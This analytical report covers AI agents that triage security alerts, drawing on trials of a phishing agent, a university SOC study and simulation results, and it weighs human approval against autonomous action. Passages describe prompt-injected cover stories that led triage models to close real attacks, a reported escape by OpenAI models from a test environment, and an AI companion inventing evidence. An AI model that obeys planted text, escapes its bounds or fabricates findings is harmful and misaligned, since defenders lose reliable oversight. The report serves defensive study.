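Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how analysts work with this agent. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes it. The trial randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 real emails:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no sign of the agent.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it called malicious first.
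- The "blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts and without knowing that an agent had sorted them.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. Each analyst's queue contained one attack labelled "not malicious" and one harmless email labelled "malicious". Both errors came with plausible explanations. For example, an attack that imitated Microsoft 365 came with the explanation written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which matched the queues.

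| Agent's verdict | Aware group's error rate | Control group's error rate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: attack called not malicious | 46% | 17% | Yes |
| Wrong: harmless email called malicious | 54% | 48% | No |
| Correct: attack called malicious | 12% | 18% | No |
| Correct: harmless email called not malicious | 14% | 35% | Yes |

The estimates are rough because each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind. Allowing only for sampling error, the 29-point gap in the first row could be from about 12 to 46 points. The order of the emails may also have contributed to the gap, because the aware group always saw the planted miss among the last 20.

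Bono concludes that analysts don't simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts. The aware group spent 53% more time than the control group on malicious emails, which supports this conclusion. But the 6-point gap in the second row is compatible with anything from 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more, so the trial can't rule out a substantial bias on these verdicts too.

The trial's scoring also gave the analysts good reason to agree with the agent. They earned four points for identifying an attack and one for identifying a harmless email. On the 20 emails labelled "not malicious", an analyst who always agreed with the agent would have scored 19 points, compared with averages of about 18.5 for the aware group and 15.7 for the control group. That analyst would have caught none of the agent's misses, so a SOC that scores reviewers this way may discourage them from looking for misses.

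### The gains in speed and accuracy

Bono calculates that, on the original emails, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. Their F1 score rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. When the agent's precision and recall were both 80% and attacks made up 20% of the emails, analysts with the agent found 3.1 times as many attacks per minute. At the same agent accuracy, the F1 score rose by 48%.

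These figures assume that analysts read only the emails the agent flags as malicious. In the trial, they read every email. The aware group took about 51 minutes and the control group 57, which was not a significant difference. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they only make sense as minutes.) Most of the speed gain therefore comes from leaving emails unread.

The method also explains the perfect precision on the original emails. Analysts read only the emails the agent had labeled malicious, and none of those were false alarms, so the analysts had no harmless emails to misjudge.

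### Should people read what the agent calls harmless?

Analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdicts still caught 54% of the planted attacks that those verdicts had missed. Bono, however, argues that analysts don't need to review the agent's verdicts, because they "are likely to agree with the agent anyway" and their time is better spent elsewhere.

The trial's error rates allow a rough estimate of what reviewing these emails would achieve. Bono says 80% precision and recall are close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. If employees reported 1,000 emails and 120 were attacks, an agent with those rates would flag 120 emails, 96 of them attacks. It would call the other 880 harmless, including 24 attacks.

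| Review of the 880 emails | Missed attacks recovered | New false alarms | Reading time | Share of all 120 attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 | 0 hours | 70% |
| Analysts see the agent's verdict | 13 | 120 | 26 hours | 81% |
| Analysts don't see the verdict | 20 | 300 | 35 hours | 87% |

The last column also accounts for the 12% of correctly flagged attacks that analysts dismissed. The control group, which had no AI, caught 79% of attacks. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono reports no significant loss of recall from leaving the 880 unread, although the unadjusted average falls from 79% to 70%.

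Either kind of review takes roughly two hours of reading for each attack recovered, plus time spent on false alarms. That is a lot of time to spend catching a crude scam, but it is worthwhile for an email that would give an intruder an administrator's password. If the agent missed a tenth as many attacks, each recovery would take about 20 hours, and Bono's policy would be much easier to defend.

### Hiding the verdict

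The last row of the table uses the control group's results because Bono doesn't report how many planted errors the blind group caught. That figure would show how much of the 29-point gap came from seeing the verdict and how much from the order of the emails.

Bono uses the blind group only to explain the speed gain. On the original emails, 83% of the gain came from reading only the emails the agent flagged, and 17% from seeing its verdicts and explanations. This implies analysts who read only the flagged emails, without seeing the verdicts, would still find about 5.6 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. Hiding the verdicts on those emails would therefore not slow analysts much.

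Hiding the verdict is harder for emails the agent has closed, because an analyst who receives a folder of 880 closed emails knows what the agent decided. Attacks made up 20% of the control group's emails but less than 3% of the closed emails in the example, so reviewers might pay less attention than the control group did. A SOC could avoid both problems by mixing a sample of closed alerts into the ordinary queue.

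Another option is to show the AI's verdict only after the analyst decides. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI. It also notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone. The trial's false explanations did not obviously conflict with the emails, so they gave analysts little to check.

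These results may not apply to other types of alerts. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* cites "controlled evaluations" of the phishing agent, which the company is extending to some identity and cloud alerts. Much of the evidence about a phishing email is in the email itself, but an analyst may have to repeat the agent's search of the logs to check a closed login alert.

### An AI companion in a university SOC

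*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is a study of human review in a working SOC. Two of the researchers spent 14 months as analysts at a large university and built an AI companion that investigates an alert and drafts a report. The companion can search records but can't change anything, and an analyst closes every ticket. From late April to July 2026, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets they chose themselves.

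Analysts reused at least part of the companion's text in 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. They removed its recommended action in 34 tickets. Some of these changes relied on information the companion did not have. For example, it gave no firm verdict on 15 alerts about a tunnelling service, and analysts closed them as harmless because students on that network often run such tunnels.

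This is evidence that the analysts made their own decisions, but nearly all their corrections went in one direction. They changed seven of the companion's verdicts from "malicious" to "harmless", but none of its 38 "harmless" verdicts to "malicious". AIDA's machine reviewer also removed false alarms without recovering missed attacks. The companion may have missed no attacks in those 38 tickets, but nobody independently checked the verdicts, so the study can't show whether the analysts would have caught one.

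How the companion presented its evidence strongly affected whether analysts used it. In the first four weeks, when it reported its findings as text, they ran only three tickets through it. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Ordinary software captured these screenshots, so the language model could not invent them. Analysts then used the companion on 105 more tickets, and in the last four weeks it handled 48% of the SOC's tickets.

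A screenshot lets an analyst quickly confirm that a search result is real, but not that the companion searched the right records. An accurate screenshot of an empty result could make closing a real attack as harmless seem more justified. In one ticket, the companion invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

The three main users estimated that the companion saved them 30% to 50% of their time, but the study didn't measure how long the same work took by hand. One of them eventually said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The researchers think their findings ease the concern that analysts will trust the tool too much, but they note that the analysts were using an unofficial tool at their own risk, which probably made them more careful. Analysts could come to trust it more if managers formally approved it.

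### The Cloud Security Alliance study

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two simulated alerts with or without a tool sold by Dropzone AI. The company supported the project and is a corporate member of the association, which says Dropzone had no influence on the content.

Participants with the tool finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. The association reports that they were also 22% and 29% more accurate. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy on the first alert as 97% with the tool and 86% without it, and on the second as 85% and 81%, which are relative gains of 13% and 5%. Both sets of figures favour the tool, but they may use different measures, and the size of the accuracy gain is unclear.

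The study covered escalated alerts, where a person had to confirm a malicious finding, so it provides little evidence on whether reviewers notice false closures. Virtualization Review suggests the tool didn't cause over-reliance, because both groups were about equally confident in their answers. That is weak evidence, since a test of over-reliance must include cases where the tool is wrong, like the errors Bono planted.

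### The case for acting without approval

Some attacks end before an analyst could approve a response. Max Imbiel, a security executive at Cloudflare, writes in the company's *Autonomous security at AI speed* that 71% to 89% of large flood attacks last less than ten minutes. Imbiel wants software to respond first and people to verify its changes afterwards. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) also favours autonomous AI because it can detect and fix threats at machine speed.

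CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. An analyst who is asleep or working on another incident can't approve isolating the machine in time.

People also get too many alerts to decide each one. Fuchs, in a paper sponsored by the security company TandemTrace, calculates that at ten minutes per alert, 4,500 alerts a day would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts. AI assistance doesn't remove this problem if a person still closes every alert. The fastest of the university SOC's three main users took a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket with the companion, and at that speed the same alerts would still occupy about 71 analysts.

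If a person must review every alert, many may therefore go unreviewed. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports that respondents to Prophet's survey left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and 60% said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident. Prophet sells a product for this problem, but the staffing calculation doesn't depend on its survey.

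People also make mistakes when no AI misleads them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six cases from the analysts' own SOC. Their decisions were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Human approval therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has understood the alert.

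### The case for a human decision

An approval step can stop a bad input from causing hundreds of wrong blocks. Software will isolate a fiftieth server just as it did the first, but a person who has to approve 50 isolations in a minute will probably suspect a fault. People may also know things that aren't in the logs, for example that payroll runs tonight or that students often use tunnels.

Closing an alert can matter just as much because it ends the investigation. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the 3CX breach to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. An agent could dismiss true alerts about trusted software as people did in that breach, but much faster.

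In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes that security leaders name an accountable person for each task they give an AI agent, and decide separately how much freedom the agent has for each kind of action. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message. Zeltser suggests that leaders can require approval for high-impact, irreversible actions and leave low-impact, reversible ones to the AI.

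In May 2026, cyber security agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand took a similar position in joint guidance on AI agents, described in Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). The agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

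### Facts that would decide a particular case

Speed is a much stronger reason to skip human review for blocks than for closures. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in breaches Google's Mandiant investigated, the median time before one criminal group handed its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Across all the investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. In a long intrusion, a person who reopens a wrongly closed alert the next morning could still prevent much of the harm.

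For a block, a SOC needs to know how long approval takes, what an attacker could do in that time, and what a wrong block would cost. It also needs to know how often reviewers reject wrong proposals. The cost rule for automatic blocking assumes that a reviewer never approves a wrong block. If reviewers reject only a share r of wrong blocks, acting automatically is better than waiting for approval when:

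p > (r × C) ÷ (r × C + L)

As before, p is the probability of an attack, C is the cost of a wrong block, and L is the loss avoided by not waiting. For the payment server in the earlier example, the threshold for blocking without review is 75% if the reviewer is perfect. It falls to 58% if the reviewer rejects 46% of wrong blocks, the rate at which the aware group rejected wrong "malicious" verdicts. That rate comes from a phishing trial, so it can't be taken as the real figure for servers, but a SOC could measure its own reviewers' rate by planting wrong proposals. If they reject few of them, improving the review may be wiser than removing it.

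Whether it is worth reviewing closed alerts depends mainly on how many are real attacks, how many of those a reviewer would catch, and how long each review takes. These can differ between alert types within one SOC. Reading every closed phishing report may be worthwhile if one in 40 is an attack and a review takes two minutes. But if one closed network alert in 40,000 is an attack and a review takes ten minutes, even a perfect reviewer would need more than 6,600 hours to find each attack.

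## Which safeguards limit outages and missed attacks?

People can't carefully review every block and closure, but a SOC can limit the harm from unreviewed decisions. Limits on blocking mostly restrict how many systems the software can affect and for how long. Each limit also removes some protection.

| Limit | Failure it contains | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on unreviewed blocks | One bad input causes hundreds of wrong blocks | In a real mass attack, machines beyond the cap wait for a person |
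| Milder action before isolation | A false alarm stops someone's work completely | A real attacker may get past the milder action |
| List of critical systems that software may not isolate | A false alarm takes down payments, or locks out the administrators who could fix it | Intruders on those systems stay connected until a person acts |
| Expiry date on every block | A rule keeps blocking real users after an attack ends | The attacker can return when the block expires |
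| Tested reversal | Wrong blocks stay in place because undoing them is slow | Undoing blocks in bulk can also release real attackers |
| Manual stop | Software keeps repeating the same mistake | Automatic protection, for as long as it is off |

### A cap of 20 blocks

Suppose a bad input would make software wrongly isolate 300 laptops in a row. If the software must stop after 20 unreviewed isolations, only 20 people lose their connection. The other 280 isolations wait for an analyst, who will probably suspect a fault.

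The same cap applies when ransomware really is spreading to 300 laptops. The software isolates 20 and leaves 280 connected. If an analyst reviews those one at a time, at a minute each, the last one waits four hours and 40 minutes. It is much faster for the analyst to decide once whether the whole burst is real, and lift the cap if it is. If that takes ten minutes, no laptop waits longer than that.

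Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on q, the probability that the burst is real. Let C be the cost of one wrong isolation and d the damage an intruder does to one machine during the pause. For the 280 machines beyond the cap, pausing saves (1 − q) × 280 × C on average and costs q × 280 × d. It is worthwhile when:

q < C ÷ (C + d)

If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $1,000 and pausing isolation during a real attack would allow $5,000 of damage per laptop, the SOC should pause only when the burst has less than a 17% chance of being real. For servers that cost $300,000 each to isolate wrongly and would suffer $100,000 of damage each, it should pause when that chance is below 75%. The cap on automatic isolations can therefore be high for laptops and low for important servers.

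For servers that share a load, the cap depends on their spare capacity. In the earlier example of ten servers, a cap of two would have kept eight in service at 87.5% load, instead of leaving none.

The cap should limit the total number of unreviewed blocks rather than the number of blocks per hour. A cap of 20 an hour would still allow 1,000 wrong blocks in 50 hours, the length of Microsoft's Adobe email incident. An intruder could also use up the cap by provoking blocks on unimportant machines, which is a reason to keep separate caps for different kinds of system.

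### Milder actions and exempt systems

A milder action costs less when it is wrong, so weaker evidence can justify it. In the earlier payment server example, wrongly isolating the server costs $300,000, and correctly isolating it avoids a $100,000 loss. Only stopping the server from contacting unfamiliar addresses would cost $10,000 if it were a mistake and avoid $60,000 of that loss if the attack were real.

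| Probability of an attack | Expected result of restricting traffic | Expected result of isolation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | loss of $3,000 | loss of $260,000 |
| 50% | gain of $25,000 | loss of $100,000 |
| 80% | gain of $46,000 | gain of $20,000 |
| 95% | gain of $56,500 | gain of $80,000 |

Restricting traffic is the best choice between about 14% and 88%. If isolation were the only option, the company would isolate the server at 75%, so having a milder option means it should require stronger evidence before isolating.

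Some systems are too important for software to isolate automatically, however high the alert score. An exemption should turn off only the automatic action and leave detection running, since attackers want these systems most. The SOC also needs someone on call who can isolate them by hand. Without both safeguards, an intruder on an exempt system could go unnoticed or stay connected.

### Ending a mistake sooner

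After removing the stale rules that had blocked real users, GitHub decided that emergency rules should be temporary by default and that making one permanent should require a deliberate, documented decision. It described this as work in progress and gave no results. For incidents in AI products, Microsoft similarly considers block lists useful for containing harm in the first hour but a losing strategy in the long run, because attackers adapt.

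Staff are slow to undo wrong blocks when they can't tell which ones were wrong. If the system records the rule, model version and input file behind each block, staff can release all the blocks that came from one faulty file with a single command. They should rehearse this with the defence out of action, because the tools they need may depend on it. During Cloudflare's outage, the login page for the control panel depended on the software that had failed.

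A manual stop limits how long software can repeat a mistake. In the half-hour example, if someone had stopped the system after three minutes, it would have made about 30 wrong blocks instead of 300. The stop should prevent new blocks without automatically lifting existing ones, because some of them are stopping real attackers.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of Australian government policy, calls for kill switches and a way to restore the last known safe state. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, also advises organisations to be able to interrupt or halt AI agents. It repeated this advice after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and entered another company's systems. An agent should not be able to disable the mechanism that stops it.

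### Minimum evidence for closing an alert

Safeguards against wrongly closed alerts can't rely on user complaints to reveal mistakes, so most of them restrict when a model may close an alert. The simplest rule forbids an agent from closing an alert when its searches found nothing. In the ALERT-BENCH test, this rule would have sent analysts 211 of the 602 attack alerts that the five earlier agent designs missed, along with 937 harmless ones.

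In the test, where 18% of alerts were real, the rule added between four and five needless reviews for each attack alert it recovered, which is a good trade. If only one alert in 1,000 were real, and empty searches still didn't help distinguish attacks from harmless activity, each recovery would take about 1,000 reviews. A SOC that sees few attacks might therefore apply the rule only to alerts about administrators and important servers.

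An agent could also satisfy the rule with an irrelevant record. A stricter version lists the checks that each kind of alert requires. For a suspicious login, the agent might have to check the account's recent logins, the device's history and any new mailbox rules.

Software must also distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed, as AIDA's ledger does. Some missing logs matter more than others. When Canale removed the records of what programs did while they ran, one detection method's recall fell from 72% to 28%. Removing performance monitoring data, which made up 14% of the events, had no measurable effect.

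A SOC should therefore stop software from closing an alert only when a log relevant to that alert is missing. If software closes 10,000 alerts a day, banning all closures during a one-hour fault in any log would send more than 400 alerts to analysts. An intruder could cause such a flood by cutting off a log, but the alternative is to let software close alerts it can't check.

### A fixed policy before the model

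Minimum evidence still leaves the final judgement to the model. A fixed policy, written as ordinary software, can instead send the most serious alerts to people before the model sees them. Canale built a complete system this way and tested it on simulated company networks:

1. Rare, severe signals, such as a program escaping from its container (the restricted space it runs in), go straight to analysts.
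2. Software combines the other signals into a risk score for each person, machine or service. It also passes some of the risk to others that appear in the same events.
3. An alert with a risk of 0.9 or more goes to analysts without a model call.
4. Gemini 4 judges the remaining alerts. It can close one only by calling it benign with a confidence of at least 0.9, and all others go to analysts.

Canale first tested the system on three simulated runs of two days each, then generated three fresh runs after fixing the design.

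| | First three runs | Three fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Detected before the model | 127 | 128 |
| Detected attacks that depended on the model | 25 | 23 |
| Attacks lost because of the model | 0 | 4 |
| Share of all attacks kept | 61% | 57% |
| False positives a day, before the model | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| False positives a day, after the model | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The policy kept about 80% of the detected attacks from being closed as harmless, whatever Gemini 4 decided. In the first three runs, the model closed 109 alerts that contained traces of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The four losses in the fresh runs show that an attack won't always have another open alert.

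Canale also found that without the confidence and risk limits on closing, Gemini 4 would have missed four attacks in the first three runs. The limits added 2.5 false positives a day, or about 11 over the four and a half days scored, which is about three needless reviews for each attack caught.

Improving the detection stage that sends alerts to the model had a larger effect. In one run, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks when it judged alerts from a simpler detection stage and 67% in the complete system, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases.

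Canale replaced Gemini 4 with a small model that always reported a confidence of 0.9. The confidence limit stopped none of the small model's closures, and the model wrongly closed 15 of the 25 attacks that the policy let it decide on. The policy still prevented it from closing the other 102 attacks.

The policy also makes it harder for an intruder to trick the model into closing an attack as harmless. In a separate test, an attacking model wrote cover stories into file names and other text that an intruder controls, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging session. Within eight attempts, it got Flash-Lite to close 56% of the attacks it targeted, compared with 30% when closures needed high confidence and a risk below 0.9. Against the complete system with Gemini 4, it hid none of the attacks in a small sample of seven. It got the targeted alert closed twice, but another alert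 remained each time.

New kinds of attack were a much bigger problem. In the first three runs, the system caught 113 of 128 attacks (88%) from the 16 types used to tune its detection rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) from ten types held out from tuning. The overall catch rate of 61% combines both groups, so it would fall if attackers used more new methods. Gemini 4 had no effect on either group's rate. The detection stage raised no alert for most of the new attacks, so limits on closing alerts could not prevent those misses.

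The simulation was also easier than real conditions because every system kept complete logs and attacks were so frequent that most of the analysts' work involved real ones. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detection methods found a team of test intruders only once while staying within 100 false positives a day. Those records came from a single source, so there was nothing to combine.

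### Tests before release

A model in use always processes data newer than its training data, so a fair test uses earlier events for training and later ones for testing. If engineers shuffle the events first, alerts from one intrusion can end up in both sets, and the model scores well by recognising an attack that was in its training data.

Duplicate records can spoil a test even when engineers keep the training and test data separate. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found identical records in their own training and test data. When they repeated the main experiments without this overlap, the broad results held, but some comparisons between update methods became weaker.

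The test should also include the software around the model. In the same study, new models looked harmful when they had to scale data using the old model's method, but the average harm disappeared when each new model used its own method.

Engineers should choose the threshold before they see the test data. Canale set one on three simulated runs, aiming for at most ten false positives a day, and applied it unchanged to seven others. The detection stage kept its recall of 71%, but it averaged 11 false positives a day and exceeded ten in four of the seven runs. A SOC that can handle only ten a day should set its threshold to target fewer. It should also test on attack types left out of training. Later data may contain mostly familiar attacks, so testing on that data alone could miss a drop on unfamiliar ones like the one from 88% to 17%.

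Engineers can test for wrong blocks by replaying recorded traffic from past surges. The recordings should include the busiest sale of the year, a failover and a month-end backup, and engineers can speed them up to simulate heavier traffic. But recorded visitors don't retry when blocked, so a replay could show the first wrong blocks but not the overload that retries cause.

The next step is to run the system on live traffic without letting it act, while it records what it would have blocked or closed. Google Cloud's preview mode and Microsoft's audit mode work this way. Analysts should judge the same alerts without seeing the model's verdicts, because automation bias would otherwise make them agree with it too often. Running the system this way exposes mistakes without risk to users, but it delays any benefit from automatic blocking. It also can't show what happens when an isolated server's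 work moves to other machines, so engineers need a small live test at a quiet time and another under realistic load.

### Monitoring after release

The rates of alerts, blocks and closures are useful warning signs because a SOC can measure them before anyone knows which decisions were right. One of Canale's file classifiers raised between 1.6 and 5.3 false positives a day in the simulation, but between 57 and 539 when harmless software from an unfamiliar build tool arrived.

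Monitoring only the total number of blocks can miss a fault in a single rule. Suppose a system averages 100 blocks a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the SOC investigates any day with more than 130. If one rule goes from two blocks a day to 20, the total rises only to about 118. Counting each rule's blocks separately would reveal the jump, but it would also create false alarms. With 500 rules and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm for each rule each day, the SOC would get one about every two days.

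A sudden fall in the block rate also matters, since it may mean that a log has stopped arriving. A steady rate doesn't show that the blocks are correct, because it counts correct and wrong blocks alike. A real attack also raises the rate, so a high rate should alert a person rather than switch the defence off automatically, which would let attackers disable it by provoking blocks.

To measure recall, a SOC has to plant test attacks and count how many the system catches. Canale proposes replaying simulated attacks every night and comparing the results with earlier ones. These tests can detect a fault in the system, but they provide little evidence of how it handles attacks that nobody thought to simulate.

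A language model's answers can vary, so one successful test isn't enough. In the cover-story experiment, Gemini 4 kept an attack open in the original run but closed it when it reviewed the unaltered evidence a second time. For the same reason, Microsoft recommends continuing to test and monitor an AI product after each fix.

### Auditing closed alerts

Suppose software closes 10,000 alerts a day, and analysts check 300 of them at random and find no attacks. If 1% of the closures were real attacks, the chance of a clean sample would be:

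0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If analysts review 300 closures and find no false ones, the true share of false closures could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 100 a day. In general, the upper limit after a sample of n closures with no false ones is about 3 ÷ n. To show that the share is below 0.1%, the closing threshold in the earlier cost example, analysts would need to review about 3,000 closures and find no false ones, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each.

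The same rule applies to a trial in which the system cannot act on its decisions. If it would make five blocks a day, collecting 300 of these decisions takes two months.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they see. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict caught only 54% of the attacks it had missed. If reviewers catch attacks at that rate, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%, or 185 attacks a day. Reviewers should therefore work without seeing the original verdict, and the SOC should plant some known attacks to measure how many they catch.

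Reviewers who check a random sample also spend most of their time on alerts that are almost certainly harmless. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 closed alerts were real attacks, and 16 of those were among 500 risky closures, such as ones that concerned administrators or rested on little evidence.

| How analysts choose 300 closures | Attacks found on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
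| At random from all 10,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 200 from the risky group, 100 from the rest | 6.4 | more than 99.9% |

To estimate the total number of missed attacks, analysts must weight each sampled closure by the number of closures it represents, which is 2.5 for a risky closure and 95 for any other. If they find six attacks in the risky group and none elsewhere, the estimate is 15. One attack among the others would raise it to 110.

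The audit therefore can't ignore the low-risk group. If a sample of 100 closures from that group contains no attacks, the upper limit on its attack rate is still about 3%, or 285 attacks among 9,500 closures. After 30 days of samples with no attacks, the limit falls to about 0.1%, provided the system and the attacks have stayed much the same. The SOC also has to decide which groups are risky before it knows where the attacks are, and the low-risk sample is the only check on that decision.

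### What official guidance asks for

The joint guidance that the US cyber security agency CISA (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and other allied agencies published in May is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It covers AI agents in general. Besides keeping human approval for high-impact actions, it asks organisations to:

- let the people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval
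- make agents stop and pass uncertain cases to a person by default
- keep a way to return to an earlier, trusted version
- increase an agent's freedom in stages, and reduce it after failures.

It also says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out much automated triage, because handling an alert about an intruder is risky and sensitive.

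The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), written for security teams, supports automated triage and response at machine speed, with human oversight of high-impact decisions. It recommends that actions taken without case-by-case approval be narrow, preapproved and reversible. It also advises organisations to test a tool in their own environment, with noisy and incomplete data, and to rehearse working without it.

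Reversibility is a sensible test for blocks but a poor one for closed alerts, because nobody reopens an alert without a reason to doubt the closure. The Australian Signals Directorate asks for continued monitoring of accuracy but doesn't say how many closures to audit.

The *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, is a preliminary draft and less settled. *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Covington, 2025) quotes a suggestion from the draft to define the conditions for disabling AI autonomy during a response. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) says participants at a later workshop were still discussing how stable the profile would be over time.

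Some vendors already document such limits. Microsoft's documentation covers reversing Defender's actions and exempting emergency accounts, and Google Cloud's covers the expiry of its automatic rules. These features are useful, but the documentation doesn't show how quickly customers have recovered from a large-scale mistake.

The official guidance likewise recommends practices without measuring their benefits. Canale's simulation gives some figures on human approval from two runs. In one, a person reviewed every alert. In the other, the model isolated a machine or account when it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed the alerts it judged benign, and left the rest to people.

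| | Person reviews every alert | Model acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain an attack | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

The model was faster but contained only about half as many attacks, partly because it closed alerts about the others. It took 16 automatic actions a day, two of them against harmless activity. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced this to 14 actions a day, with an average of 1.3 wrong. A SOC could keep much of the speed by letting the model isolate low-impact machines while people review the alerts it marks for closure, but Canale did not test that combination.
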